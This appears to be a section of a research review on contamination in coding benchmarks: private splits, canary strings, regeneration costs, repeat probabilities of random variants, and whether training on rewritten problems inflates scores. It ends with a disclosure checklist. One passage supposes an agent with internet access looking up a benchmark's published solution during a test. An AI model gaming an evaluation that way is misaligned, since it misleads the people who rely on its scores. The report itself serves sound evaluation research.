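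Even if a rewritten benchmark is kept private, its seeds are public. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five types and conclude that a private test set prevents only one, direct exposure to the test items. It doesn't help when a model has trained on the material behind the items, which here is the well-known benchmark that supplied the seeds. An unseen story rewrite still has the same answer as its seed, so an agent with internet access could look up the published solution during the test. Privacy helps much more when the rewrite changes the solution.

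A builder can also publish some problems and hold back the rest. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. On average, the 28 tested models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, a gap of about one question in 30. Later testers can use this gap as a baseline. If newer models do clearly better on the public questions than on the private ones, the public ones have probably leaked.

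Two simple additions make a split between public and private files easier to trust. The builder can publish a hash of the private file, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The builder can also put a canary string, a unique random code, in the public files to help developers filter them out of training data. A model that can complete the string has almost certainly seen it.

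Under the third policy, regeneration, writing the problems is cheap, but checking them can take a long time. Zhang and colleagues estimated a cost of ten cents per problem for their edited benchmarks, which comes to $50 for 500 rewrites. If a person needs ten minutes to check each problem, each batch of 500 takes about 83 hours to check.

Scores on a new batch also can't be compared directly with scores on earlier ones. A builder can estimate the difference in difficulty by running a few older models on both batches. If they average 60% on the old batch and 52% on the new one, the new batch is probably about eight points harder for models of similar ability. A new model's 56% on the new batch is then a better result than another model's 60% on the old one. This method works only while companies keep the older models available, and it fails if those models had trained on the old batch.

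Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the internal numbers that a model computes while reading the questions, instead of the questions themselves. A model can continue from these numbers to an answer, but developers can't use them for ordinary training, which needs the text. The idea suits coding benchmarks less well than they suggest. They would publish the expected answers as plain text, and a reference solution with its tests reveals most of a programming problem. Testers would also need access to a model's internals, which companies don't normally give for closed models.

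### How often random variants repeat

DyCodeEval can give each evaluation new stories, because it picks the scenario and context at random. Chen, Pusarla and Ray calculate how often two variants of a seed would share the same scenario and context. With |*S*| scenarios, |*C*| contexts for each scenario and *M* variants, they give the probability of at least one repeat as

$$P \le 1-\exp\left(-\frac{M^2-M}{2\,|S|\,|C|}\right)$$

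Fifty scenarios with 50 contexts each make 2,500 combinations. If ten variants are generated by choosing combinations at random, the probability that at least two share a combination is approximately 1 − e^(−90/5,000), or about 1.8%.

The inequality sign is the wrong way round, though the error makes no practical difference here. With two variants, the chance of a repeat is exactly 1 in 2,500, and the formula gives very slightly less. Counting pairs gives a correct upper limit. Ten variants form 45 pairs, each with a 1 in 2,500 chance of matching, so the probability of a repeat is at most 45/2,500 = 1.8%.

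The figure applies to a single seed. With ten variants of each of HumanEval's 164 problems, about three seeds would have a repeated combination on average. With 60 variants of one seed, a repeat is more likely than not. The chance that two complete benchmarks use the same combination for every problem is negligible.

The calculation assumes that every combination is equally likely, but language models tend to produce some ideas more often than others. If half of the draws fell on just 100 combinations, the chance of a repeat among ten variants would be about 11%. However, Chen, Pusarla and Ray ignore the randomness of the rewriting itself, which can produce different sentences from the same scenario and context.

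A more serious limitation is that all 2,500 variants have the same correct program. Publishing one variant with its solution reveals the answer to the other 2,499, so new wording gives little protection against the soft contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. Variants that change the solution offer more protection but take more work to renew, because each one needs a new reference solution and new expected outputs.

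### Training on rewritten problems

Developers can use the same techniques to make training data, which was Evol-Instruct's original purpose. Xia and colleagues partly credit training on evolved exercises for WizardCoder-33B-V1.1's lead over Phind's model on EvoEval's difficult set. Their results suggest a simpler explanation, that the two models started from different base models. The table lists each beside another model built on the same base.

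| Model | Base model family | HumanEval | Difficult | Combine |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WizardCoder-33B-V1.1 | DeepSeek-Coder | 73.8% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Coder | 78.0% | 47.0% | 31.0% |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B-V1.0 | CodeLlama | 61.6% | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B-v2 | CodeLlama | 70.7% | 22.0% | 25.0% |

Most of the 26-point gap seems to come from the base model. The older WizardCoder, which also trained on evolved exercises, did about as badly on the difficult set as Phind's model. However, within each pair, the WizardCoder model is behind on HumanEval and on combined problems but one or two problems ahead on the difficult set, whose prompt most resembles its training. That lead could easily be luck, and DeepSeek's own training data may have included similar exercises.

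*BenchEvolver* reports a better-controlled experiment, in which one model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, trains on different sets of problems. The seeds were 880 LiveCodeBench problems from before January 2025. The same model rewrote only the seeds it had solved in all five attempts, and a rewrite was kept if the model solved it in some attempts but not all. This produced 586 rewrites from 404 seeds.

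The model was trained with reinforcement learning, making 16 attempts at each problem. It earned a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for one that didn't, with a small penalty for an answer that contained no code. Training then reinforced or discouraged each attempt according to how far its reward was above or below the average of the 16. If all 16 attempts pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Making a solved problem hard enough that the model sometimes fails makes it useful for training again.

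The table shows pass@1 after training. The first two test sets contain existing contest problems. The third is the medium set that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for LiveCodeBench-Plus, as it stood before the final selection.

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Pro easy (96) | Gemini's rewrites (35) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| Seeds | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
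| Rewrites | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| Seeds and rewrites | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

Some of the gain probably comes from better coding skill. People wrote the problems in the first two test sets, so familiarity with machine-written problems can't easily explain an improvement there. But adding the rewrites to the seeds gained only 3.6 points on the first set and 2.1 on the second, or about three and two problems respectively. Each trained model's score is the best one reached during training, averaged over two runs and chosen on the test set itself. The untrained model's score wasn't selected this way, so the table overstates the overall benefit of training. The comparison between the three training sets is fairer because their scores were all selected the same way.

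Familiarity with the style may explain part of the gain on Gemini's rewrites. Training on rewrites instead of seeds added 4.6 points there, but only 2.5 and 1.0 on the contest problems. *BenchEvolver* argues that the gain isn't an artefact of one generator, because Gemini wrote the test problems and gpt-oss-20b wrote the training problems. This makes it unlikely that the model merely learned its own habits. But both generators followed the same procedure, with prompts that required one dominant algorithmic idea, no hint of that idea in the statement and exact rules for breaking ties. A model could learn this style whichever generator wrote the problems.

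Difficulty could produce the same pattern. Gemini's rewrites were the hardest of the three test sets for the untrained model, and practice on hard problems may help most on other hard problems. In a set of 35 problems, 4.6 points is also less than two problems. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train the model on human-written contest problems as hard as the rewrites. If it then did equally well on Gemini's set, the difficulty of the training problems would be enough to explain the gain. Each training run cost about $800 and took 40 hours, so two runs of this control would cost about $1,600.

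To renew a benchmark, Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates its problems, so that others can make new ones. They consider this a remedy both for leaked problems and for models that have learned the general pattern of a test. But a developer can use the published procedure to generate any number of training problems in the benchmark's style. New test problems from that procedure would then differ from the training problems only in their details.

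*BenchEvolver* proposes a "living benchmark" with regular versions, held-out tests and documented checks, whose problems could also serve as training material. The builder has to remove each problem from the test before using it for training. The builder should also change the prompts from version to version and include some problems written by people.

### What to disclose

Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail, and current practice is far from that. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine how 38 documents, including model reports and benchmark papers, described one of their evaluations. Only 11% fully reported whether others could regenerate the test, 13% gave full details of the test software, attempts and computing budget, and 5% fully reported their controls against direct contamination. The coders often disagreed, so these percentages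 are rough. A report on a rewritten benchmark should give:

- the seeds, the date each one became public, the rule for choosing them, and a link from every rewrite to its seed
- the full prompts, and the exact versions and settings of the generator and any judge models
- the share of drafts rejected at each stage, and the seeds that produced nothing
- the fault rate in a random sample, and a second score without the faulty problems
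- for each model, the number of pairs in which it solved both versions, only the seed or only the rewrite
- margins of error that treat all the rewrites of one seed as a group, and the number of attempts per problem
- the result of a fresh-problem control
- the conditions of each run, including time limits, reasoning settings and internet access
- the version of the benchmark, and which parts are public and since when

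It helps to publish the share of rewrites that were rejected, because it can change what a score means. When *BenchEvolver* rewrote 27 problems from SciCode, Gemini 3 Flash produced at least one accepted rewrite for 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only 8. Two benchmarks made from the same seed problems can therefore cover very different material, and a reader who sees only the finished problems wouldn't know.

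Some entries will have to be "unknown", which Angulo and colleagues accept if the report gives a reason. For example, an outsider usually can't find out whether a closed model was trained on the seeds. But a fresh-problem control needs no access to the training data, so if its result is unknown, the most likely reason is that nobody ran it.
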